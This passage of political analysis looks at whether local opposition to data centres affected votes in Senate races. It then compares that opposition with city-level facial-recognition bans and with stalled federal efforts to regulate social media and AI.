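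Large majorities of voters, nationally and in every close Senate race, opposed a data centre in their own community. CBS News concluded that this benefited Democrats because most opponents of data centres voted for them, but that figure alone doesn't show a benefit. If Democrats won 54 percent of the vote and data centres changed nobody's vote, about 54 percent of opponents would still have voted Democratic. To show an effect, an analyst would have to find that opponents moved towards the Democrats more than similar voters who didn't mind data centres.

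Republican voters are more informative because most of them also opposed a local data centre, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Their opposition was not enough to outweigh party loyalty. It might matter more in a primary, where the candidates belong to the same party, or in a local vote on a particular site.

Earlier laws on facial recognition suggest that public opinion has more effect on local policy than on national policy. Brookings reported that 56 percent of American adults trusted the police to use the technology, and that bills to regulate it had stalled in Congress. Yet Somerville, Massachusetts, and the California cities of San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley banned police use, and California suspended its use in police body cameras for three years. Opposition was stronger in some places than in the country as a whole, and groups such as the American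 Civil Liberties Union campaigned for the restrictions.

Democrats and Republicans both wanted to rein in social media companies but disagreed about what the companies had done wrong. Democrats worried about privacy and manipulation, and Republicans about bias against conservatives. Federal legislation stalled even though both parties were angry. The 82 percent who wanted AI carefully managed could divide in the same way over a specific bill. Opposition to a data centre is more specific, because opponents want the same decision from the same local officials.
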